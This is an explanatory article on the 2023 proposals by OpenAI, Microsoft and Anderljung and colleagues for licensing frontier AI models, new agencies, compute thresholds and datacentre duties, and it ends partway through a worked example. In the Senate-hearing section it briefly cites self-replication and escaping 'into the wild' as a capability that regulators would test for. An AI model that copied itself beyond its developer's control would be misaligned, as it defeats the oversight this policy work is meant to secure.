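# Licensing regimes and new AI agencies proposed by frontier developers in 2023

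## What did AI developers propose in 2023, and what does licensing mean?

In 2023 several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to license the most capable AI models. A licence is government permission that a company needs before it starts an activity and that the government can revoke. For an AI model, it could cover training (a development licence), wide release (a deployment licence), or both. US law required neither at the time.

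The idea reached governments through three sets of proposals. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and then argued for an international authority over far more powerful future systems. Days later, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a five-point blueprint that included licences for some models and some datacentres. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing alongside milder forms of oversight. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, but they did not write on their employers' behalf.

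### Foundation models and training compute

The models in question are foundation models. A developer trains such a model on broad data, typically huge collections of text and computer code, and other people can then adapt it to many different tasks. A text model is first trained to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Anderljung and colleagues explain that models trained this way can also translate, summarise, answer questions and complete code. Unlike a system that only recommends videos, a foundation model can be built into a great many products, some of them in fields where mistakes endanger people. This is one reason for regulating the model itself as well as its uses.

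OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, in March 2023, and the model became the reference point for the debate. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The company also said that GPT-4 remained less capable than humans in many real-world situations.

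To train a model like this, computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. This mostly involves adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Engineers call these calculations floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total number is the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A machine that performed a trillion operations every second would need more than 600,000 years to do this. Developers finish in months because they run thousands of much faster chips at once.

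That number is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which based it on the training hardware and the length of the training run and labels it "low-precision". OpenAI published a 98-page technical report on GPT-4 but, as IEEE Spectrum noted, left out the model's size, architecture and training method.

Lawmakers care about compute because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and because, as Epoch AI points out, models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests. A compute threshold is a rule that covers every model trained with more than a set number of FLOP, such as 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. A capability threshold covers any model that can do specified dangerous things, so someone has to test for those abilities.

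Compute is a workable filter at first, but it becomes less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 the group had identified more than 30. It estimates that one of them, xAI's Grok-3, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, some 22 times as much as GPT-4. Better data and new algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although they tentatively suggest a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's compute.

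### From the pause letter to the July paper

The first prominent call for new AI regulators that spring came from outside the companies. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They also wanted new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, and liability for harm, but they did not ask for licences.

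The pause letter's signatories spoke as individuals. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, both named in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, and Elon Musk, named in the headline of Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). The signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

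The White House took a gentler line. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. President Biden stopped by and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). According to the White House's own *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems, let others evaluate them, and secure them against attackers. They referred the executives to two non-binding documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The executives committed to "continue engaging".

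Twelve days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than the administration had. He testified on 16 May before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded his opening suggestion that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence, Altman, speaking for OpenAI, answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

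On 22 May, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on its website, signed by Altman and two fellow founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They addressed the more distant problem of superintelligence, which they define as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They asked for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activity.

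Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for regulation in the *Financial Times* the same day, but in more general terms. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, contrasted the two men's appeals with the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who feared that early government rules would be too restrictive and preferred an agreement among the key players.

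Microsoft published its blueprint on 25 May, partly in response to the White House's request for commitments. Its five points range from existing government safety frameworks to partnerships between government and business. The third includes licences for the most powerful foundation models and a new agency to administer them. The blueprint uses "we" to mean Microsoft throughout, and the company's president, Brad Smith, signed the foreword.

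The July paper, by Anderljung and colleagues, has a different kind of authorship. Four of its 24 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, two list Google DeepMind and one lists Microsoft; the rest come from universities, think tanks, a law firm and other organisations. They state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer. They asked for three things: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some mechanism to make developers comply. Licensing is one option they consider for making developers comply.

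### Voluntary standards, registration, enforcement and licences

"Frontier AI Regulation," published in July 2023, considers three ways to get developers to follow safety standards: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that punishes breaches, and licensing. It treats registration and reporting separately, as a way for regulators to see what developers are doing. These four arrangements differ in when the government steps in and what it must know by then. OpenAI's and Microsoft's proposals included some of the same arrangements.

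With voluntary standards, experts write down good practice and companies choose whether to follow it. Cybersecurity works largely this way in the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, publishes frameworks that firms adopt because they find them useful or because customers expect it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023, follows the same model. The government needs enough expertise to write a sensible standard, but it doesn't need confidential information from companies or the power to refuse them anything. Companies that ignore the framework face no penalty, although Microsoft suggested that governments could build it into their purchasing rules, so that firms wanting public contracts would have to comply.

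Registration and reporting rules require a company to tell a regulator what it is doing but not to wait for approval, so on their own they would not let the regulator stop a dangerous release. Banks, which also need a licence to operate, must verify who their customers are, assess how risky each one is, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities, but they do not need a regulator to approve each payment. An AI developer might likewise have to declare that it was about to train a model above a compute threshold. The regulator would need a legal right to the information and staff who can understand it. Anderljung and colleagues would also protect whistleblowers, since companies can hide information from a regulator that relies on their own reports.

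Under after-the-fact enforcement, the law sets rules, companies go ahead without asking permission, and a regulator or court punishes those that break them. Graham's example at the Senate hearing was a ladder. Standards exist for ladders, but manufacturers don't need a permit for each design, and a buyer whose ladder fails can sue. A supervisory authority is a regulator that enforces mandatory rules on the public's behalf, with the power to investigate, order changes and punish breaches. Parts of this already applied to AI in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that US agencies had promised to crack down on harmful AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Such an authority needs investigators, the power to impose penalties, and enough expertise to prove a breach. It can often rely on accidents or complaints to identify what to investigate.

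IBM wanted to stay close to this model. Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself, and to rely on existing regulators. Part of her argument was that Congress would need time to build a new agency, while real harms were already occurring. Senator Chris Coons replied that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. She also conceded that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence.

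The case against relying on punishment alone depends on the harm being hard to undo. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a foundation model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not noticed, and that it may spread quickly once it is out. A manufacturer can recall a faulty ladder, but a company that lets the public download a model has no practical way to collect the copies. OpenAI's founders made the same point about superintelligence more bluntly: "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." The argument also depends on the harm being severe. For most present-day harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, a court can order a remedy afterward, and OpenAI's founders themselves thought the risks of 2023's systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

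Under licensing, the regulator decides before an activity begins. Graham contrasted the ladder with a nuclear power plant, which nobody in the United States may build without the approval of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant submits its design and safety evidence, and construction or operation cannot begin until the regulator has examined them and given its approval. Graham wanted an agency that could also take away an AI company's licence, and Altman agreed that this "should be part of what an agency can do". A licensing regulator needs everything the milder systems need, plus detailed information from the applicant, the expertise to judge a product before it has caused any harm, and the power to refuse.

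The difference matters most when the regulator is unsure about a product. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the product stays on sale until somebody proves a breach, whereas under licensing it stays off the market until the applicant has satisfied the agency, and the applicant bears the cost of the delay. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with reactors, but an AI agency in 2023 would have had far less to go on. The July paper conceded that the exact threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" was unclear, that its definition was too imprecise for a law, and that some of the strictest safety practices it envisaged were still "nascent".

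Some licences are easier to get than a reactor's. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) gives as examples permits to drive, hunt, fish or start a business, some of which take an afternoon to get. A politician or executive who calls for "licensing" has therefore said little about how strict the requirements would be or who would fail to meet them.

A licensing agency would still need other arrangements. It needs some form of reporting to learn who is training large models, standards for judging applications, and penalties for developers who never apply. OpenAI's founders imagined companies first adopting parts of the future rules voluntarily, then individual countries making them law, and an international authority coming later. They wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" from all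 these rules, and called licences and audits "burdensome" for them.

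## What kind of licensing agency did OpenAI ask the US Senate to create?

Answering a question at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences from developers that broke its safety standards. He was more cautious in his written testimony for the hearing and did not ask for a new US agency there.

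### The written testimony

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, argued that companies working on the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted incentives for full compliance but did not describe any.

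Altman's written testimony suggested licensing or registration requirements, so Congress could have followed it by requiring registration alone, with no power to hold back a model. But he wanted the rules to cover development as well as release, so a strict version might have required one permission to train a model and another to release it.

Under Altman's proposal, a broad range of experts and organisations would write the safety standards and update them regularly through "multi-stakeholder processes". He didn't name a body to run these processes. He also asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work globally. Six days later, OpenAI's founders went further and called for an international authority.

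His opening statement was softer still, with "might consider" in place of "should consider", and he paired licensing with testing instead of registration.

### The three-point plan

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Gary Marcus suggested an agency before Altman did, telling Senator Dick Durbin during questioning that the United States probably needed "a cabinet level organization" for AI. Lindsey Graham then asked Altman whether the most effective approach was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman replied, "We'd be enthusiastic about that."

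Soon afterwards John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who worried that Congress might regulate AI badly, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman asked for an agency, a set of safety standards and independent audits. Microsoft endorsed this plan nine days later.

Altman said the agency would license an "effort", which could mean a model, a project or a whole company.

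The standards would centre on what Altman called "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model can do specified harmful things. A model would have to pass them before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", where its developer could not recall it. OpenAI had already tried something similar before it released GPT-4, when it arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to do a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions.

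Experts outside both the company and the agency would audit whether a model met the stated safety thresholds. Marcus said in his written testimony that, to his knowledge, OpenAI had not submitted to the independent audits it had called important. Altman had told the senators that OpenAI engaged external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". The two men may have meant different things by an audit. OpenAI set up the Alignment Research Center's evaluation itself, and Altman did not suggest that the Center could have stopped the release.

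Altman did not spell out the order of the steps, but he seems to have intended that a developer above the threshold would apply for a licence, run the required tests and have outside experts confirm the results before release. The developer would lose the licence if it later broke the standards.

Kennedy asked for more information about the tests at the hearing, then asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman (2023) replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing of that model, and described how the company decided what to release. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times, staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that they considered safe enough.

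A company can make its own decisions that way, but a regulator that refuses a licence should be able to tell the applicant which test the model failed. Five weeks after the hearing, Altman still had no list of pass marks.

### Compute or capability?

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated and asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman offered two ways to define it.

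He said the easiest approach would be to license models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though he was not sure it was the best. The threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to license any model with capabilities that lawmakers specified. He thought this would be "harder to do" but more accurate.

His view is understandable, since a compute threshold could miss a dangerous model built with a better algorithm and catch a huge but harmless one. When pressed for examples of the capabilities he had in mind, Altman first asked to follow up later, then suggested the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

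However, a capability test can show who needs permission to release a model but not who needs permission to start training one, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Altman wanted the rules to cover both. He told Kennedy that, under OpenAI's internal procedure, a safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, "often due to significantly superior compute resources". A regulator that wanted to step in before training would probably also have to use compute to predict a model's capabilities.

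Altman's persuasion example also fits poorly with his wish to license only future models. Marcus had already told the senators about a preprint which found that talking to opinionated language models changed users' views, so a persuasion threshold, read literally, might have covered chatbots already on the market. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what sort of licensing scheme he envisaged, Altman told her that it was not "for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning, roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In June he limited his support to "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Helping to create novel biological agents is a narrower ability, so it better suits a scheme meant for future models.

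Altman said several times that regulation should spare smaller developers. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale, and that only systems above the threshold would need licensing "in a very intense way". When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the risks of an agency, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, because a small company could not handle the same burden as OpenAI. He also worried that rules might slow American companies and let China or another country move ahead.

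Altman told Welch that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", since a smaller model could also cause great harm, but he never said what those things were. Under a capability threshold, a start-up whose model could help someone make a novel pathogen would need a licence however few people it employed. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, saying heavy rules might "keep out the little players" while achieving very little else.

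### How Graham's licence compares

Graham's revocable licence closely resembles Altman's plan, but the two differ in which products they cover and which harm they are meant to prevent. Graham thought the threat of being put out of business would make companies careful.

Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence but set no threshold. Altman said yes without mentioning the limit he later gave Hirono. A law based on Graham's wording might have required a licence for ChatGPT itself.

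Graham was also thinking mainly about consumers. He began with a mother who repeatedly asked a social media company to stop its users from bullying her child, got no response, and could not sue after the child's suicide. He saw statutes, lawsuits and agencies as governments' three tested ways to protect people from products, and he also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. Altman agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility, but the tests in his own plan were for rarer and more extreme dangers.

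Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought the courts might do better than an agency, since agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed giving anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI, though he supported clearer laws. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but said they could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation.

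### Montgomery's and Marcus's alternatives

Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want regulation to start with a licence. In her written testimony she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for each product depend on its use, not on the wrench. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would therefore face lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets credit or housing. For high-risk uses, companies would have to assess possible effects on the public, test the system for bias, and attest that they had done both.

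Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator would struggle to sort models by use. Montgomery's approach works better once a system is in use. She said a lender that discriminates is responsible whether it relied on a person or an AI tool. Her approach does much less to address a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model before anyone misuses it, which Altman's tests were meant to catch.

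She also softened her position during the hearing. Graham asked whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology, and she said, "I don't think so." When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI, she answered, "Oh, absolutely."

Marcus supported both a licence and an agency, and in some respects he wanted more than Altman did. He wanted a review process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before companies can sell them. A developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. The agency would monitor products after release and could order their withdrawal. He also wanted public funding for research into more trustworthy AI.

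He also proposed a different threshold, based on the number of users. He worried most about a company releasing a product to about 100 million people with no outside review. He was willing to let research continue, and he suggested that a company might release something to a million or ten million people first and find the problems then. Users are easy to count, and this threshold would have covered ChatGPT. It would work poorly for a model that a few people could use to do serious damage, and a capability test is more useful in that case.

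Marcus wanted close scrutiny of existing products such as AutoGPT, an open-source program that could use the internet and write source code. Developers outside OpenAI had built it soon after the company released plug-ins for ChatGPT. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a tool.

Gary Marcus had called for an international AI agency in *The Economist* that April. He told Durbin that companies might welcome one, because training a separate model to suit the rules of each of about 190 countries would be enormously wasteful, but he admitted that the diplomacy was "over my pay grade". Altman agreed that the United States should act first but that the rules had to work globally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Altman had proposed "a U.S. or global agency", which combines two separate exchanges. He described the licensing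 plan to Kennedy and discussed global oversight with Durbin and others.

### What the plan left undefined

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, was open to a new agency but warned that it would fail without money and scientific expertise. You could create ten of them, he said, and the companies would "run circles around 'em". Altman's plan had little to say about how to avoid this, and it left other basic questions open:

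- Who would run the agency? Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and he offered to recommend other people. He did not say who would appoint the agency's leaders or how it would pay for staff able to check a leading laboratory's work. Hirono asked whether he had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, and he didn't choose between them.
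- What exactly would it test? Self-replication, persuasion and help with biological agents were examples, and he did not say how well a model would have to do on any of them to fail.
- What would happen to a company that broke the rules? The agency could withdraw a licence, but Altman did not mention fines, or a penalty for a developer that never applied. Nor did he explain what would happen to a model already in use by millions of people when its developer lost its licence.
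- Could a developer appeal? He gave no deadline for a decision, no grounds for a refusal and no way to challenge one.
- Who would choose and pay the auditors? If the developer did, the auditors would have a reason to please it. He also did not say whether the agency would have to accept their findings.

In June Altman acknowledged in writing that it was still an open question how to define the models that needed a licence and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily. He suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt "state-of-the-art" security and safeguards. He also insisted that any regime protect the information companies disclosed, since a regulator that collected the details of the most powerful models would be a target for theft.

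## What would Microsoft's blueprint have licensed?

Microsoft wanted governments to license a small class of very advanced AI models and the datacentres behind them. Companies that only built products on those models, or used such products, would have needed no new permission in most cases. The licences belong to the third of the blueprint's five points:

1. Governments and companies should build on existing safety frameworks, beginning with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Microsoft promised to apply it to all its own AI services, and it suggested an executive order making companies that sell critical AI systems to the US government declare that they did so too.
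2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, should have safety brakes, which detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system.
3. The law should follow the structure of the technology, with different duties for the companies that build applications, train models and run datacentres.
4. The public should be able to find out more about AI systems, and academics and non-profits should have better access to them.
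5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI on social problems, including threats to democracy.

At the launch in Washington, Microsoft's Brad Smith called the third point "the most substantive part" of the paper. It was still an outline, and the company called its licensing plans "early ideas" that needed more work.

### Why the law would have layers

Microsoft proposed separate rules for applications, models and datacentres, which together it called a "tech stack". A chatbot, for example, is an application. It sends a user's question to a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another, and the model runs on specialised chips in a datacentre. Different companies may own these parts.

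GPT-4 is an example of how companies can divide the work. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed it on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built exclusively for them west of Des Moines, Iowa. The machine had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many calculations at once. Microsoft ran the finished model on Azure, its cloud service, and its business customers could build applications on GPT-4 through an API without holding a copy.

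Microsoft wanted each duty to fall on the company best placed to carry it out. For example, a bank that used one of those applications to judge loan requests would know its own lending rules but could not see how OpenAI had trained the model. OpenAI could test the model for dangerous abilities without knowing whose loans the bank had refused.

### Existing law for applications

Microsoft did not ask for licences for ordinary applications or, in many areas, for any new law. It pointed out that a bank may not discriminate by race or gender in mortgage lending, whether or not it uses AI. IBM's Christina Montgomery had told the Senate much the same about lenders nine days earlier. Smith said he could not imagine a lawyer getting far by telling a judge that a machine was to blame.

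Microsoft wanted to regulate at this level because it thought the effects of AI on people depend on the setting. In many cases a company can test for those effects only once it knows what the application will do and whom it will affect. Microsoft agreed with Montgomery about applications but thought the models and datacentres underneath them needed new rules.

Microsoft wanted agencies to have the money and staff to apply existing laws to AI. It said that the Food and Drug Administration would need AI experts to examine how companies used AI in drug trials, and that the Federal Aviation Administration would need them for aircraft design. It also offered to support training for judges and lawyers.

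The mortgage example is simple because the bank is clearly answerable to the borrower. It is harder to say who should ultimately pay if the bias came from the model. Microsoft noted that several organisations often share responsibility, but it did not suggest how a court should divide it.

### Licences for highly capable models

Microsoft gave two main reasons for treating the most advanced models differently. These models' abilities are hard to predict, since developers who trained larger models had found unexpected abilities that they could not have seen in smaller ones. Microsoft also thought that some developers would be careless or malicious, so the public could not rely on the leading companies' self-restraint.

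Microsoft admitted that, even after rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the full extent of a model's abilities only by releasing it to a limited number of users. This is a good reason for outside checks, but it also means that a model could pass every test before release and still do something unexpected. A licence based on those tests would therefore not be enough, and the company wanted developers' duties to continue after release.

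Microsoft proposed a new government agency to run the licensing system, which would have three goals:

- It would make sure that developers met safety and security objectives when they built and released these models. Microsoft did not list the objectives.
- It would require developers and the regulator to share important information quickly enough to act on it.
- It would help countries with similar aims to cooperate. Microsoft warned that it was "currently trivial" to move a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from one country to another, so national rules could not contain a model on their own.

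Microsoft expected a developer to notify the regulator before a large training run and to assess the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities. The developer's own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release, and there would be "multiple checkpoints along the way". Limits on release would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage it. After release, the developer would have to check that the safeguards still worked and that people remained in control of the model. Smith added in his speech that developers should tell the government about problems that arose.

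An agency could write a rule about advance notice fairly easily once it had decided what counted as a "large" run. But Microsoft did not say what it meant by a checkpoint, which could be anything from a meeting at which the developer reports its progress to a point at which training must stop until an official approves the next stage.

In July, Microsoft (2023) published a list of voluntary commitments, which included support for a licensing regime and measures it would take without one. It promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model of its own. It also promised to have at least one independent expert "red team" the model before release, meaning deliberately try to make it misbehave. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft would share summaries with "key stakeholders" in a way it considered appropriate.

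These promises partly overlap with the proposed licence, but Microsoft would choose the experts and decide who saw the results and whether to release the model. Under a licence, a regulator would at least see the evidence and could presumably refuse approval.

### Would developers have needed permission to train a model?

In the blueprint's chart of the proposed rules, the developer of a highly capable model gets a licence for deployment after meeting safety and security requirements. The chart has no separate permission for training. Microsoft also offered to help governments set the conditions for a licence "to develop or deploy" such a model, which sounds as if development would need a licence too.

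Smith's speech fits the chart better. He wanted the agency to know about a model's testing "before such a model is deployed", and he compared AI with aeroplanes and cars, which need approval as products. But the blueprint also gives "licensees" duties that apply before there is a model to inspect, such as giving advance notice of training. Those duties would make more sense if the agency licensed the company, the way regulators license banks.

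Whether developers would need a licence or only have to give notice matters to anyone worried about training itself, because a regulator that was merely notified of a dangerous project might have no power to stop it. The phrase "to develop or deploy" suggests that Microsoft was open to a development licence, but the company did not describe how a developer would get one.

### Compute first, capabilities later

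Microsoft wanted licences to be required only for "the small number of AI models that are very advanced in their capabilities", and it described two ways to identify them.

Microsoft called training compute "one tractable proxy" for a model's capabilities but, like Altman, thought more efficient algorithms would make it less reliable. A threshold based on capabilities would last longer but, as Altman had said, would be harder to write. It would cover models that were highly capable in areas important to safety and security, and models with breakthroughs that people needed to understand "before proceeding further".

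As a compromise, Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold, as the best option available, and developing it into a capability threshold "in short order". It went a little further than Altman by saying which threshold should come first, but it gave no FLOP figure, named no specific capability and set no date for the change.

Like Altman's plan, Microsoft's would probably have needed a compute threshold for training and a capability threshold for release. Without a compute threshold, developers could not have told which planned training runs were "large" enough to report.

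In a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Microsoft said it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a joint safety review before a model's first release or later deployment. The two companies set up the review process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4. The arrangement shows that companies can work with such thresholds, but writing one into law is harder. The partners can discuss a borderline case and review it anyway, whereas a developer facing a legal duty needs to know in advance whether it applies.

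It is also unclear whether the licence would have covered GPT-4. Microsoft used GPT-4 to illustrate what highly capable models could do, which suggests it would, but Altman had told the Senate that licensing was not meant for the abilities of existing models. The blueprint contains no rule for models already on the market, so a developer could not tell whether it would need a licence for a model it had already released.

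It was also unsettled who would define the class of models to be licensed. GeekWire reported that the new agency would, but Smith was less definite at the launch, saying "we'll have to decide exactly what the definition is." In the blueprint, Microsoft said that it and other leading developers would share their specialist knowledge to help governments define the threshold.

### Licences for datacentres

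Microsoft argued that a licensing system for models would also need to cover the datacentres developers depend on. Training an advanced model takes specialised chips, skilled engineers and a huge amount of computing power. A regulator would find a large datacentre easier to locate and inspect than a file of model weights. Microsoft compared the idea to telecommunications rules, which also place duties on companies that run important infrastructure.

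To get a licence, the operator of an AI datacentre would have to show that it had adequate cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture". It might also have to show that it complied with export controls, the government's limits on sending sensitive technology abroad. Once it had the licence, Microsoft suggested four continuing duties:

- The operator would protect highly capable models from attack. This would probably include exchanging information about threats with the model's developer and the regulator.
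- It would check who was using a model in certain cases, such as sensitive uses. Microsoft also suggested that operators might report any substantial use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate.
- It would help the government enforce export controls on chips and models as those rules developed.
- It would be able to intervene if an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure went wrong and the brakes in the application failed.

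The reports on compute may be the most useful of these ideas, because they would help the regulator find developers that had not announced their training runs, perhaps to avoid the rules. The operator would still see a customer using thousands of chips for weeks, and the regulator could check whether that customer had given notice.

This check could send the regulator many false alarms, since a customer running a popular chatbot may also use many chips. A developer could evade it by training a model partly with one provider and then moving the weights to another, so that neither saw the whole run. The duty would also do little about a company that trained a model in its own datacentre, since that company would be reporting on itself. Microsoft wrote that developers could build or operate their own infrastructure if they met the standards, and Smith said that "any company" could do so, although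 few companies could afford a machine like the one in Iowa.

The blueprint is also inconsistent about which datacentres need a licence. In the chart, the licence covers "training and deployment", but in the text it covers datacentres "used for the testing or deployment" of highly capable models. Read literally, the text would exclude a datacentre used only for training, even though reports of large runs would matter most there.

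Microsoft probably meant to include training. Elsewhere, the blueprint discussed operators of infrastructure on which models are "developed and deployed", and Smith mentioned both development and deployment in his speech. Microsoft later published an edition for India with the same mismatch between its chart and its text. There, Microsoft treated the datacentre licences as slightly less urgent, saying that enforcement would "ultimately" require rules at that level.

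### KY3C: cloud, customers and content

Microsoft grouped some of the duties in its plan under the name KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content". It adapted the idea from the checks that banks make on their customers.

Under "know your cloud", the developer of a powerful model would have to know which datacentres it used and choose licensed ones. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) told the Senate in September that developers "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". An operator without a licence would lose the business of every developer that followed the rules, so it would have a commercial reason to apply.

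Under "know your customer", companies would check who was using a model, at least for sensitive purposes. Microsoft thought the company that dealt directly with the customer should do the check, whether that was the developer, the application seller or the cloud operator. Microsoft admitted that it had not worked out who should collect and keep the information in each case.

Identifying a model's users is difficult when access is sold through an API. A software company might pay a cloud provider for access, then sell an application to thousands of people. The cloud provider may know nothing about those people, and the software company may know little more than their email addresses. Asking everyone for identification would be intrusive and expensive. If companies checked only the sensitive uses, they would first have to recognise them.

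The comparison with banks also has limits. A bank can look for signs such as a sudden large transfer, but a chemistry question may look the same whether it comes from a student or someone planning an attack. Identity checks would help a company block a known criminal, but they would not show what an unknown customer intended.

In June, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Smith acknowledged in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that the Act did not expressly require companies to know their customers. He thought KY3C would still help them meet the Act's "spirit and obligations", and said Microsoft would help its own customers apply such checks.

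"Know your content" is mainly a duty to label. Companies would tell the public when AI had produced content such as video or audio, and when someone had used it to alter certain kinds of original content. Microsoft wanted this in "important scenarios" and accepted that it would require new laws. The company had begun labeling voluntarily, adding information about origin to images from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer. Labels work best for honest companies, since a person who makes a fake video to deceive voters has every reason to remove the label or use a tool that does not add one.

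### The public registry of high-risk systems

Microsoft's fourth point included a national registry of high-risk AI systems that anyone could inspect. Each entry would list where a system was in use, what it was for, and what its operators had done to make it safe and protect people's rights. Microsoft wanted the entries written for readers without technical knowledge.

The registry is separate from the licences and would describe systems in use, such as a program that helps officials decide who gets a public benefit, rather than the models inside them. A simple system with serious effects on people could belong in the registry even if its model was too weak to need a licence. A harmless writing tool might never appear there, even though the highly capable model behind it would need a licence.

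Microsoft did not say which systems would count as high-risk or whether registration would be compulsory. It pointed to several European cities, including Amsterdam, that publish explanations of the algorithms they use, and suggested that the United States could explain "how it uses AI" in the same way. A registry like Amsterdam's might cover only the government's own systems. Smith also supported the EU's planned database of high-risk systems and wanted governments to consider the idea for an international code. Microsoft kept the proposal in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), published in July.

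### An example: from training to release

Suppose Congress had passed the blueprint's rules and the agency had chosen a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (Microsoft suggested none). A start-up wants to train a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on computers rented from a cloud company. The training would take about ten weeks on 10,000 chips that each perform 500 trillion useful operations a second.

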